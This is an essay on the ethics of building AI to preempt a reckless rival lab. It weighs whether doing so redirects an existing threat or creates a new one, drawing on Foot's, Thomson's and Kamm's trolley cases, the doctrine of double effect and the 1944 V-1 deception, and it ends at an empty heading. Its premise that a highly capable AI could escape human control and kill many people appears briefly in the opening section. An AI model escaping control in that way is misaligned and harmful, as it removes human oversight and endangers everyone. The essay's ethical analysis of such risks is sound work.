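# Building AI to preempt a reckless rival: redirecting an existing threat or creating a new one

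## The question and the ideas it rests on

Preemptive building means developing a dangerous technology to get there before a developer one considers more dangerous. In artificial intelligence, developers defend it by arguing that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better that they do. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, reasoned roughly this way. They thought that an AI system far more capable than people might escape human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, and that a less careful company would build such a system if they stayed out.

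A company that builds AI to preempt a reckless rival can be described favorably as redirecting a threat, since something dangerous is already heading for people and the company steers it onto a less deadly course. A critic could say that the company creates a new threat, since its own system endangers people and would have endangered no one if the company had stayed out. The distinction matters because many moral philosophers judge the two acts differently. They would let a bystander turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) reports, they would not let anyone set a trolley rolling at the one to save the five.

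The defence also conflates two thoughts, "someone will build it anyway" and "better us". The first is an old excuse, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a page of notes for an ethics course, gives the example of someone applying for a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. The applicant agrees that it would be better if nobody did such work, but takes the job because somebody else otherwise will. The applicant claims only to make no difference, whereas someone who says "better us" claims to make a good one. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, lists the two thoughts separately among the likely motives of AI executives, and adds that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it.

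After three years on OpenAI's safety teams, William Saunders set out the second thought step by step in *Principles for the AGI Race*. Alice is considering an action that would be bad, judged by its effects on everyone else, but would raise her chance of beating Bob to the technology. She believes the world will do better if she wins than if Bob does, and she judges that this gain outweighs the harm. She only weighs total benefits against total harms and never asks whether she may do the harm at all.

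### Why a better total may not be enough

Much of moral philosophy accepts constraints, which are moral rules against doing something to a person, such as killing, that hold even when breaking them would bring about more good or prevent others from breaking them more often. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that constraints do not come from special relationships, so they protect strangers too. In the standard example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for the organs, and almost everybody says the surgeon must not.

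The last part of the definition is surprising. Suppose that two murderers will each kill an innocent person tomorrow unless Anna kills a third innocent person today. A rule to minimize killings would require Anna to kill, but a constraint forbids it. Philosophers call the reason behind the constraint agent-relative because it belongs to a particular agent. Anna has a reason not to kill, which is different from a reason to reduce the number of killings. Parental duties are also agent-relative. A father ought to feed his own children, and he can't fulfill that duty by letting them go hungry while he persuades two other fathers to feed theirs.

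If releasing a system that may kill people breaks a moral constraint, the fact that the rival would probably have killed more does not justify preemptive building, since the constraint covers exactly that kind of situation. A defence must show that building is exempt from the constraint, as well as that it would lead to fewer deaths. Philosophers have proposed several exemptions. On some views, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person does not count as causing a death by speeding up one that was about to happen anyway, or by redirecting an existing threat from many people to a few. This is why it is appealing to describe preemptive building as redirecting an existing threat.

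Not everyone accepts that constraints exist. If killing is so terrible, it is hard to explain why morality would forbid a killing that leads to fewer killings overall. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of deontology, after the family of theories that includes constraints, and they have not agreed on a solution. Consequentialists judge acts by outcomes alone, so they reject constraints and would settle the question entirely by the arithmetic below.

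It might be the whole question for some deontologists too. On a popular moderate view, constraints lapse once the stakes pass a threshold. Torturing an innocent person is wrong if it saves two lives but permissible if it saves a thousand. Human extinction would seem to pass any threshold. But on one version of the view, the threshold rises in proportion to the wrong, and gambling with everyone's life is among the gravest wrongs. The high stakes then strengthen the lab's case but also raise the threshold it must meet, so they don't obviously favour the lab.

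Another view treats constraints as rules for people who are bad at predicting consequences. The blog essay *What Deontological Bars?* starts from this view, arguing that nobody should assassinate an elected leader because far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than actually are. It then imagines one AI company whose product has a 90% chance of ending in disaster and another whose product has an 80% chance. It concludes that such a rule probably doesn't forbid supporting the second company, because the norm against supporting AI companies has already broken down. The essay concedes that the same reasoning would let someone take a job as a concentration camp guard because they would be slightly less brutal than the other guards. Agent-relative constraints avoid this serious problem, because they bind each person however many others ignore them.

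### Killing, letting die and side effects

Whether a lab breaks the constraint against killing if its system gets out of control depends partly on what counts as killing. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water kills the swimmer, while someone who withholds a life preserver from a drowning swimmer lets the swimmer die. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who introduced the trolley case, drew the line by looking at the chain of events that ends in the death. In her view, a person kills by starting the chain or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and lets someone die by leaving it running or by removing an obstacle in its way.

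Many philosophers think that killing takes far more to justify than letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Warren Quinn's defence of this view: if others could rightly destroy a person's body whenever they stood to gain more than that person lost, the body would belong to the community and not to the person. James Rachels raised the best-known objection. He described one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another who comes in meaning to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches. Most people struggle to see a moral difference between the two. Quinn replied to this sort of case that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even though one would have been much harder to justify.

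On Foot's account, a lab that builds a catastrophic system starts the chain of events that leads to the harm, even if a rival was ready to build one. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an SS officer, Franz, tortures a prisoner to death. His colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same moment if Franz had stayed at home. Franz still kills the prisoner, and Hans's readiness does not make the killing any less wrong. The lab also starts the chain if the harm was unlikely. A poisoner who adds small doses to a victim's meals has killed the victim if the victim dies, even if there was a fair chance that the poison would fail.

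So the lab's options seem unequal. If it builds a system that causes a catastrophe, it has killed people, whereas if it stays out and the rival's system causes one, it has at most let people die. However, the system may act in ways its makers never chose, and Fiona Woollard has argued that how the distinction applies to people who design machines depends partly on norms and conventions that nobody has settled yet. That leaves the lab some room to dispute that it killed anyone, though presumably not to deny that the system is its own.

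The doctrine of double effect draws a different line. It is the view that harm intended as an end or a means is harder to justify than harm foreseen as a side effect. A bomber who aims at civilians to break the enemy's morale intends their deaths; a bomber who aims at a munitions factory and knows that civilians nearby will die does not. The traditional version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, has four conditions:

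- The act itself is good or at least neutral.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good is weighty enough to make up for the bad.

The careful lab seems to meet the doctrine's requirement about intention, since its plan does not include anyone's death. But plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that agents must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. A lab that appealed to the doctrine while refusing every precaution that involved a sacrifice would not satisfy it. The doctrine also cannot decide by itself between redirecting a threat and creating one, because it sorts harms by intention and a person can do either without intending anyone's death.

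### A simplified case

The numbers and characters in this case are invented. A careful lab and a reckless rival can each build a powerful AI system. The labels "careful" and "reckless" are assumptions, not judgments of any real company.

If left alone, the rival brings a 20% chance of catastrophe. The careful lab's system brings a 5% chance. Whether building it lowers the total risk depends on displacement, meaning that the careful lab's system replaces the rival's, either because the rival never builds one or because hardly anyone uses it. With displacement, the world faces only the 5% risk. Without it, both systems exist, and the race has pushed the rival into taking more chances, raising its risk to 25%. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither system causes a catastrophe is 0.75 × 0.95 = 71.25%, so the total risk is 28.75%.

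Write *p* for the chance of displacement. If the careful lab builds, then

total risk = *p* × 5% + (1 − *p*) × 28.75%.

When *p* is 50%, the total risk is about 16.9%, lower than the 20% from the rival alone. When *p* is 30%, it is about 21.6%, so building makes things worse. The break-even point is about 37%. Being four times as safe as the rival therefore doesn't make "better us" true unless the lab also has a decent chance of keeping the rival's system out of the world.

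Without the race effect, the rival's risk would stay at 20% whatever the lab did, and *p* = 30% would be enough. The total without displacement would be 24%, and the break-even point would fall to about 21%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical analysis of the AI race, calls the lab's attitude "benevolent preemption" and argues that it speeds the race up, because a developer that believes its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own is more afraid of losing and so feels morally bound to deploy sooner. This explains how the effect could arise but not how large it would be, so the five extra points are a guess.

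The 5% covers everything the careful lab ever releases. Häggström warns against applying a tolerable level of risk to each new model separately, because at a 2% risk per release, a few dozen releases would make human extinction more likely than not.

In practice, developers who want to build would have to estimate all of these figures, so Saunders asks for a wide margin. He writes that benefits 1.1 times the harms would not justify imposing a serious risk on others, while benefits ten times the harms perhaps could. In the simplified case, the benefit of building is the 15-point drop in risk if displacement succeeds, and the harm is the 8.75-point rise if it fails, each multiplied by its probability. At *p* = 50%, the benefit is only about 1.7 times the harm. A tenfold margin would require a displacement chance of about 85%.

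### The lab's own five per cent

Suppose the numbers do favour building, by whatever margin seems right. May the lab impose its own 5%?

A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise almost certainly die, and if the patient dies during it, nobody calls it murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to criticise the doctrine of double effect. The surgeon does not intend the patient's death, but does intend to impose a smaller risk of death in order to remove a larger one, so the doctrine can't explain why the operation is permissible. The careful lab is in a similar position, because it hopes to keep out a 20% danger by deliberately putting a 5% danger in its place.

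However, patients normally agree to their operations, whereas nobody has asked the people the lab puts at risk for their consent, and it is unclear how anyone could. Häggström points out that giving every affected person a veto would stop nearly all large projects, and that anything weaker hardly counts as informed consent. He thinks the companies instead need democratic consent from the public, which they don't have.

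The constraint against killing cannot forbid every risk of killing, because then nobody could drive a car. Deontologists have only recently begun to work out what constraints require when the outcome is uncertain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the matter open. One of its examples is a mining blast that might knock a man into the path of a trolley and so save five people further down the line. If the miners could permissibly take the same chance of diverting the trolley onto someone, may they set off the blast?

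The difficulty is clearest in the lab's best case, where it is certain to displace the rival. In twenty of a hundred imagined worlds, the rival would have caused a catastrophe if left alone, and the careful lab prevents it in nineteen. In the other eighty, the rival's system would have done no harm, but the careful lab's system causes a catastrophe in four. A consequentialist would build the system because it prevents more catastrophes than it causes. But in those four worlds the lab kills people whom nobody would otherwise have harmed, so it cannot claim that it merely redirected a harm that was already coming to them. It can claim to have redirected an existing threat only if that threat was the risk of catastrophe, which those people did face.

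## Turning a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one

The idea that it is permissible to redirect a threat comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which imagines the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. The essay compares the driver with a judge. Rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless the judge punishes someone for a certain crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and sending him to his death. Both choices trade one life for five. Yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most are appalled by the idea of framing an innocent man.

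According to the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because only the judge needs someone to die. If the man on the track found a foothold at the side of the tunnel, the driver would have no reason to kill him. Foot once found this convincing but gave it up, partly because of a hospital case. The staff could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. His death would be only a side effect, so the doctrine should permit the staff to make the gas just as it permits the driver to turn the trolley, yet making the gas seems wrong.

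Foot explained all these cases by distinguishing negative duties to refrain from injuring people from positive duties to help them. The driver will run somebody over whichever way he steers, so his conflict is between negative duties, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge and the hospital staff have to choose between injuring one person and failing to help five. Foot held that the duty not to injure is generally stricter, though she left open whether saving enough lives could outweigh it.

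She also applied this to threats by other people. If a tyrant will torture five people unless you torture one, you may refuse, because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to stop others from injuring them. A reckless rival makes no such demand, but the careful lab's reason for building has the same structure as the reason for obeying the tyrant. The lab would endanger people itself so that someone else does not endanger them more. If it stayed out, it would injure nobody, which is an option Foot's driver does not have.

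### The bystander, the surgeon and the footbridge

In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) pointed out that Foot's explanation covers only the driver. Suppose the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If she leaves the switch alone, she kills nobody and lets five people die. If she throws it, she kills one. On Foot's account she is in the same position as the judge, so she should not throw it. Thomson thought the passer-by was permitted to throw it. Although the trolley company has made the driver, not the bystander, responsible for safety, Thomson held that anyone who sees a trolley, a boulder or an avalanche heading for five people may deflect it onto one.

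Why, then, is the transplant surgeon not permitted to kill the healthy patient? The surgeon would also be killing one person instead of letting five die. Thomson called this puzzle the trolley problem.

The surgeon's use of the patient does not seem to fully explain why the surgeon may not operate but the bystander may turn the trolley. The surgeon could save no one if the patient vanished just before the operation, whereas the bystander could still save the five if the man on the side track vanished. In a variant by Thomson, however, the side track loops back to the five, and only the man's body will stop the trolley before it reaches them, so the bystander does need him there. Some people feel more uneasy about this version, but Thomson did not believe that an extra piece of track could make a major moral difference. In Foot's hospital case, the staff would use nobody, yet they are still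 not permitted to make the gas.

Thomson proposed that two facts about the bystander explain why she may act:

1. She saves the five by making something that threatens them threaten one person instead.
2. She does this by means that do not themselves infringe any right of the one.

The surgeon fails the first condition because the organ failure threatening the five patients never comes to threaten the healthy one. The second condition rules out pushing a very large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even if a bystander has no other way to stop it. The push would make the trolley threaten him instead of the five, but toppling a person off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. By contrast, if the bystander turned the trolley and it somehow missed the man on the side track, the bystander would have done him no wrong.

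Thomson counts everything the bystander has to succeed in doing to save the five as part of her means. If she wobbles the handrail that the large man is leaning on, she has to get him into the trolley's path, so toppling him is part of her means. She therefore can't defend herself by arguing that nobody has a right against wobbled handrails.

The second condition is also a matter of degree. Most people would let the bystander trespass on the one man's land to reach the switch, because such property rights are minor. Thomson was much stricter about promises. In one of her variants, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track, invited hospital patients to eat there and guaranteed that no trolley will ever come down it. She thought the mayor clearly may not turn the trolley onto a patient who relied on that guarantee, and was surprised that some people disagreed. An AI company that had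 promised the public never to release a certain kind of system would be much like the mayor, even if releasing it would prevent something worse.

The man who is killed still has a complaint even when both conditions are met. Thomson suspected that the bystander wrongs him, though permissibly, by sacrificing his life without his consent. If she is right, even a lab with a good claim to have redirected a threat would have wronged the people its system harmed.

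### A falling ceiling and a cloud of fumes

Thomson then adapted Foot's hospital case to isolate the first condition. Six patients are recovering, and the ceiling is about to fall on five of them. The staff can hold it up by pumping a support mechanism, but pumping will release lethal fumes into the sixth patient's room. Thomson thought it clearly impermissible to pump. In a second hospital, the heating system of the building next door is already giving off lethal fumes, which are drifting towards a room with five patients. Thomson thought it permissible for the staff to deflect these fumes into a room with one patient.

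In both hospitals, five people live and one dies from breathing fumes. The staff never touch him, have no use for his body and don't want him dead. Only the source of the fumes is left to explain the difference. The neighbour's fumes were going to kill somebody whatever the staff did, while the pump's fumes didn't exist until the staff started pumping.

She called the permission in the second hospital a "distributive exemption". It lets people arrange for something that will do harm anyway to harm fewer people. She needed an exemption because she accepted Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights trump utilities, which means that saving a net four lives can never by itself justify a killing. The bystander can add that the trolley already threatened people and would have caused deaths even if she had done nothing.

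Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be an exemption for this and for nothing else. She defended the exemption on the grounds that it permits the acts that intuitively seem clearly permissible and rules out the ones that intuitively seem clearly wrong. That may be good enough for trolleys, where most people have firm intuitions to check it against. But the lack of an underlying reason is a serious weakness when someone wants to extend the exemption to AI, because we can't check whether that reason also applies to a company racing a rival and can only ask how closely the company resembles the bystander.

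At first sight, building AI to preempt a reckless rival bears little resemblance to turning the trolley. It looks more like Judith Jarvis Thomson's hospital case, in which running a pump stops a ceiling from falling on five patients but releases lethal fumes into another patient's room. The rival's system corresponds to the falling ceiling, and building the careful lab's system corresponds to running the pump. However good the lab's reasons, its system would put people at risk in a new way.

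The lab might reply that the real threat is the reckless rival, and that it is dealing with that threat. Thomson considered a villain who will bring a ceiling down on five people unless we send fumes into one other person's room. We might regard the villain himself as the threat to the five, but sending in the fumes does not make him a threat to the one instead, so we still may not do it. She would let us deflect a trolley that a villain had set rolling. Her test is whether we move the existing danger, regardless of whether a person or a brake failure caused it. A lab that took over the rival's system and made it endanger fewer people would fit her description much better than a lab that built its own system.

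The lab's defenders could also say that two AI systems built with similar methods for similar purposes are really one threat. Thomson left some room for this argument by conceding that people could invent cases where it is unclear whether a threat is new. She said it would be enough if our verdicts in those cases were unclear too.

### Thomson's change of mind

In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley. In *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), the philosopher Frances Kamm explained Thomson's new argument and tried to defend the earlier view that turning the trolley is permissible.

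Thomson's argument uses a switch with three settings. If the bystander does nothing, the trolley kills five workmen. If she throws the switch to the right, it kills one. If she throws it to the left, it kills her. Thomson held that a person who wants to do a good deed, and could make the sacrifice it requires, may do it only if she makes that sacrifice herself. So the bystander may not turn the trolley to the right. She is not morally required to die for five strangers either, so she may leave the switch alone.

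The original case has no left-hand track, but Thomson thought that the bystander still couldn't decently force the workman to make a sacrifice she would refuse to make herself. Thomson also argued that even a bystander who would gladly sacrifice herself may not sacrifice the workman, because he has no duty to give up his life and has not agreed to do so.

The driver's case is different because he will unjustly kill five people if he doesn't steer. Thomson concluded that he must steer towards the one, or towards himself if he can. This brought her back to Foot's original explanation. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) describes her as despairing of a solution to the trolley problem and deciding that it didn't need one.

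Kamm replied that we may often impose burdens on others that we would not volunteer to bear ourselves. A witness may give evidence that sends someone to prison, though she need not testify against herself. We may draft someone into the army even if neither they nor we would have volunteered. Kamm also thinks I may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, even if I would not use the shield when the trolley would bounce towards me. Fairness requires me to accept that others may do the same to me.

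These examples don't settle much. Kamm allows that perhaps only a government may draft people, and anyone who doubts that the bystander may turn the trolley will probably doubt the shield case too. Her objection about the driver is harder to answer. If he may kill one person because he would otherwise kill five, it should not matter how he does it. He would be allowed to press a button that topples a man off a bridge in front of the trolley, or to set off a bomb that stops it, knowing that a fragment will kill someone nearby. Kamm thinks he may do neither. The driver's permission is therefore limited to certain ways of killing, and we need something like the distinction between redirecting and creating a threat even if Thomson was right about bystanders.

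Kamm also offers what she considers a better argument for Thomson's conclusion. A trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will disconnect a life-support machine he owns, which is keeping five others alive. Kamm thinks he should turn it right and let the five die. This raises the question of why he may kill one to save five in the original case. Her tentative answer is that the five on the track have a complaint about a trolley running into them, while the five on the machine have no complaint when he withdraws help he was free not to give.

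Other philosophers have resisted the reversal. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, calls her later view illuminating but mistaken. William FitzPatrick, in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (2023), argues that with a small revision, Foot's theory can permit the bystander to turn the trolley. According to Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays, FitzPatrick bases this permission on reasonable norms about how people share the risk of death in public spaces. People have lived with railways and roads long enough to have some idea of which risks they share there. An AI lab would have more trouble using this argument, because it is hard to name a similar norm for systems that might kill everyone.

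One of Kamm's points matters whichever view is right. She thinks the man on the side track may send the trolley back if he can, even if the bystander was permitted to turn it towards him. People don't have to accept being endangered just because someone else is permitted to endanger them. By the same reasoning, a lab that is permitted to build its system could not justly complain if the public stopped it.

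### Is a lab the driver or a bystander?

A company that has not yet built anything dangerous is a bystander. It did not create the rival's system, and if it stays out, at worst it lets people die. Thomson first held that a bystander may redirect a threat but not create one. She later concluded that a bystander may not redirect one either, so on her later view, showing that the company would only be redirecting a threat would not justify its actions.

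A company that already has a dangerous project under way looks more like the driver. If it continues, its own system may kill people, so it has a negative duty to change course. Suppose its current design carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a different design would carry 5%. If the company had to release one of them, it should release the second.

The trolley driver can defend steering into one man only because his brakes have failed. A company can usually stop training a system or decline to release it, so if it compares itself to the driver, it must explain why it can't stop. It might answer that a reckless rival would then take the lead. That is a reason to worry about the rival's system, but it doesn't show that the company can't stop work on its own. Even a company that has done dangerous work for years is a bystander to what the rival builds, and being the driver of its own project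 gives it no special permission to interfere with the rival's.

If the company helped to cause the rival's project, say by publishing the methods or starting the race, it can be compared to the surgeon in one version of Thomson's story. The surgeon poisoned five patients to inherit their money, now repents, and will have murdered them unless they get organs. Thomson thought that the surgeon still may not cut up the healthy patient. The choice at that moment is between killing one person and letting five earlier victims die, and having poisoned the five does not make it permissible to kill the one.

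Kamm's view is a little more generous. She imagines a driver who is thrown clear of his trolley and lands beside the switch. Although he started the trolley, he would now only be letting the five die if he did nothing. She thinks he may turn the trolley but may not topple anyone off a bridge to stop it. Having started it may oblige him to do what a bystander is only permitted to do, but in her view it doesn't permit him to kill in ways a bystander may not. A company that feels responsible for the race therefore has a stronger reason to reduce the danger, but roughly the same limits on how it may do so.

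The switch with three settings fits the lab imperfectly. Thomson objected that the bystander forces on someone else a sacrifice she would not make herself. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the lab's staff too, so they can't easily be accused of this. Thomson's other argument still applies, because the rest of the world has no duty to accept the danger and has not agreed to it.

The lab may also have options that burden only itself, such as spending its money on safety research that anyone can use or on campaigning for laws that bind the rival. In Kamm's example, someone who could stop a murder by shooting the murderer in the leg is not permitted to kill him instead. Similarly, if less harmful measures would hold back the rival about as well, the lab must not build its AI, even if building it would be permissible as a last resort.

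### The flying bombs of 1944

The British government once had a chance to redirect a real threat. In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs, an early kind of cruise missile, at London. To learn where the bombs were landing, the German engineers asked their spies in the city, many of whom were by then working for the British. According to *London under attack* (Burri, 2016), the bombs were falling short. About ten days into the attack, the average point of impact was in Dulwich, some four miles south-east of the presumed target at Charing Cross station. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee for home defence, proposed that the double agents choose which hits to report so that the Germans would think they were overshooting. The Germans would then shorten the range, and the centre of the bombing would move about six miles further south-east.

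Officials estimated that this would save 1,600 lives a month compared with letting the Germans believe they were on target, and 2,200 compared with giving them an accurate picture. The military chiefs supported it, but the War Cabinet's ministers refused, arguing that it was not the government's place to authorise something that would cause more casualties in parts of South London. They asked instead for reports that would only confuse the Germans. In mid-August the Cabinet partly gave way and let the agents encourage the Germans, within limits, to believe they did not need to lengthen their range.

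Whether the deception saved lives is disputed. ChiswickW4's *Did MI5 Make More Flying Bombs Land on Putney?*, an article on a local news site, quotes Sir John Masterman, who ran the double agents, as saying that it saved "many thousands of lives". That looks high even if everything went to plan. The military chiefs let the scheme begin in early July, and the main attack from France ended around the start of September. At 1,600 lives a month, the scheme would have saved about 3,000 in that time.

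Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, mapped the 2,420 V-1s that hit the London region and concluded that the deception did not significantly change where they fell. They put the average point of impact for the main attack in Dulwich, where it had been in the first days. Dulwich is 5.6 kilometres from Tower Bridge, which they take to be the most likely aiming point. That error was less than 4% of the distance flown, so the V-1's crude guidance system alone could explain it. German missile officers also said later that they never changed their aim. Other historians, counting bombs up to March 1945, have put the average in Beckenham, about eight miles from Charing Cross, which fits a successful deception better. The deception may have saved anywhere from no lives to a few thousand. The ministers, however, had only the forecast, and they did not doubt it.

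Findlater Stewart's plan seems to meet both of Thomson's conditions. The Germans were going to bomb London anyway, the false reports would make the bombs threaten fewer people, and lying to an enemy doesn't infringe the rights of people in South London. Yet the ministers balked. To explain why, Burri considers a rule against ever interfering with an evil plan when this endangers innocent people who would otherwise have been safe, but she rejects it because it would forbid every defensive war. She thinks equality is a better explanation. A government owes all its citizens equal protection, and by approving the plan the ministers would knowingly have put the brunt of the attack on some of them. In this they were a little like Thomson's mayor, who had given a guarantee to the people on the side track.

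Burri thinks the ministers were right to feel this objection but gave it too much weight. Confusing the Germans would not have protected everyone equally either, but would only have made it harder to predict who would suffer, while saving fewer people. She concludes that redirecting the bombs was the better choice. In a later article, *Why moral theorizing needs real cases* (2020), she still holds that redirecting them could have been part of the best response, and adds that ideas from invented cases help us understand the decision but don't easily settle it.

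This was about as clear a case of redirecting a threat as real life offers, yet elected ministers responsible for both groups of people hesitated to approve it. A private lab has no comparable authority over the people it would put at risk. The comparison also makes the lab's plan look better than it is, because to do what the lab proposes, the British would have had to launch flying bombs of their own, hoping to keep the deadlier German ones out of the sky.

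### What most people think

Thomson reported that everybody she had asked thought it wrong to push the large man off the footbridge, but larger samples are less unanimous. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, cites earlier research in which about four-fifths of participants approved of pulling the lever and about half approved of the push. People therefore distinguish between the two cases much less sharply than philosophers' examples suggest, and roughly one person in five shared Thomson's later doubts about the lever.

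The largest cross-cultural comparison, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), drew on 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. It found the same qualitative pattern of preferences in every country, though its strength varied substantially. In Lillehammer's collection, Natalie Gold surveys the cross-cultural research and more cautiously describes the evidence as limited and mixed.

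It is unclear what such findings can prove, because a majority can be wrong about what is permissible. In the same collection, the psychologist Joshua Greene argues that experiments have exposed patterns in our moral intuitions that we cannot defend once we examine them. Guy Kahane and Jim Everett warn that the answers psychologists label "utilitarian" often have little to do with utilitarianism, so a person who approves of the push need not favor maximizing welfare in other cases. But the evidence matters more to Thomson's exemption than to most moral principles, because she could give no deeper reason for it and relied on its agreement with intuition. She therefore needs those intuitions to be widespread and trustworthy.

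The two best-known dilemmas, pulling the lever and pushing a man off a bridge, also leave out the case that matters most for preemptive building. Pushing the man involves shoving him and using his body as a brake, and people may object to either. The staff who pump up the ceiling do neither, and neither would a lab that builds AI to preempt a rival. Someone's answers about the lever and the push therefore tell us little about whether they would let the staff start pumping.

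## Sending a second trolley to stop the first

In a case designed by Kamm, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a second trolley is running along another track, where it will harm no one. A bystander can save the five by turning the second trolley so that it knocks the first off course, but on its way the second trolley will run over someone else. The bystander doesn't push this person or use him to stop the trolley, and the rescue would work just as well if he jumped clear. Kamm still thinks the bystander is not permitted to turn the second trolley, although she would permit turning the first onto a side track where it kills one person.

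This case is much closer to preemptive building than the lever or the footbridge. The first trolley corresponds to the reckless rival's system, the second to the careful lab's, and the collision to displacement. If anything, the comparison is too favorable to the lab, because the second trolley was already rolling, but the lab would have to build its system. Kamm's bomb case matches that detail better. She thinks a trolley's driver must not set off a bomb to save the five if a fragment will kill a bystander.

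Kamm used the two trolleys to answer Thomson. After Thomson changed her mind, she had to explain why so many people think the bystander may turn the trolley. She suggested that people judge a killing by how drastic an assault it involves, and that turning a trolley seems mild. But a bystander who sends the second trolley also does nothing more drastic than turn a trolley. If Thomson were right, people should accept sending the second trolley too, and Kamm doubts that they would. Kamm was relying on her own judgement, not a survey.

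### Why the second trolley is different

One explanation is that the man on the side track dies under the same trolley that would have killed the five, whereas the second trolley threatened nobody until someone sent it. This is close to Thomson's view that we may redirect a threat but not create one. Kamm finds that view too narrow. Suppose the five are sitting on a large lazy Susan in the trolley's path. The bystander can't redirect the trolley, but he can turn the lazy Susan to carry them to safety, where their weight will set off a rockslide that kills someone else. Kamm thinks he may turn it, although the rocks threatened nobody until he did. She thinks he may also turn it in another version, where the lazy Susan pushes a person standing beside it into the trolley.

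If she is right, creating a new threat is sometimes permissible. A lab could then admit that it isn't redirecting an existing threat and might still have a defence, if building its system is permissible for the same reason as swinging the table.

Kamm thinks what matters is how the rescue is related to the thing that does the harm. The five are safe from the trolley as soon as they are out of its way, whether they move or it does, because being out of its way is what their safety consists in. When the trolley moves away, its departure and their safety are two sides of one event, and Kamm calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of its departure. The second trolley makes the five safe only by hitting the first and making it move away. Kamm calls the second trolley a mere means because it causes the greater good without being part of it or its flip side.

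The trolley's turning away is only the first moment of the five people's safety. Kamm counts that moment as part of the greater good because it begins the years of life that outweigh one death. If the five would die a moment later anyway, the bystander should not divert the trolley.

### The Principle of Permissible Harm

Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm turns these judgements into a general test. It permits a rescue when the harm comes from:

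- the greater good itself, as when the five reach safety and their weight brings down the rocks;
- something whose flip side is the greater good, as when the trolley turns away from the five and hits one person.

It forbids a rescue when:

- a mere means directly harms someone, as when the second trolley or a piece of the bomb hits a bystander;
- the harm is itself a mere means, as when a man falls in front of the trolley and his body stops it.

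The doctrine of double effect would rule out using the man's body as a brake, but it does not rule out the second trolley or the bomb on the ground of intended harm, because the deaths they cause are side effects. Kamm's principle rules out all three, so it is harder for a careful lab to satisfy.

The principle is more lenient about indirect harm, where the rescuer's device only disturbs something dangerous that was already there, than about harm the device does itself. Suppose doctors need a gas to save five patients, and the gas is harmless in itself but shifts the air currents, which carry deadly germs to someone else. Kamm thinks the doctors may use it even if they know this will happen. If the second trolley hit nobody but shook loose some rocks that killed a person, she thinks sending it would "perhaps" be permissible. The length of the causal chain doesn't matter, so an elaborate contraption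 that eventually killed someone with its own parts would still harm directly.

Kamm applies the same limits to people who are trying to save their own lives. The five may run from the trolley, or shield themselves even if the trolley bounces off the shield and kills someone, but they may not stop it with a bomb that kills someone. So the lab's staff have no extra permission to act just because the rival's system would endanger them too. They could still build shields, which Kamm describes as devices that harm nobody unless something else runs into them. Software that protected power grids from a rogue AI system would fit that description much better than a powerful new system would.

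Two harder cases test the principle. In the first, Thomson's loop, the side track circles back to the five, and the turned trolley would hit them from behind if a man's body did not stop it. The bystander seems to use the man as a mere means, as in the footbridge case, but Kamm would let the bystander turn the trolley because doing so removes the original danger to the five. The man's body only stops a new danger that the turn created. In the second case, the bystander also gives the trolley an extra push to make sure it reaches the man. The bystander may not do this, because the push would do nothing except make the trolley hit him.

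In the other case, the track does not loop, but a runaway tractor is also heading for the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will hit a man, and this will stop the tractor. Here the principle forbids turning the trolley. The tractor already threatened the five before the turn, so hitting the man is needed to achieve their rescue, not just to preserve it.

Kamm then found a version of the case in which her principle gives the wrong answer. The trolley kills the man on the side track, but it also rolls over a switch that stops the tractor, so his death does nothing to save the five. Turning the trolley seems permissible. Yet the five are still in the tractor's path when the trolley leaves, so the trolley's departure does not amount to their being safe. Kamm concluded that she had tied permission too closely to the greater good as a whole. It can be enough that turning the trolley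 frees the five from one threat, if innocent means deal with the rest. Any version of the principle for AI would need this change, because a world without the reckless rival would still contain other dangers. But the change doesn't justify sending the second trolley, which only causes the threat to go away.

### Substitution and subordination

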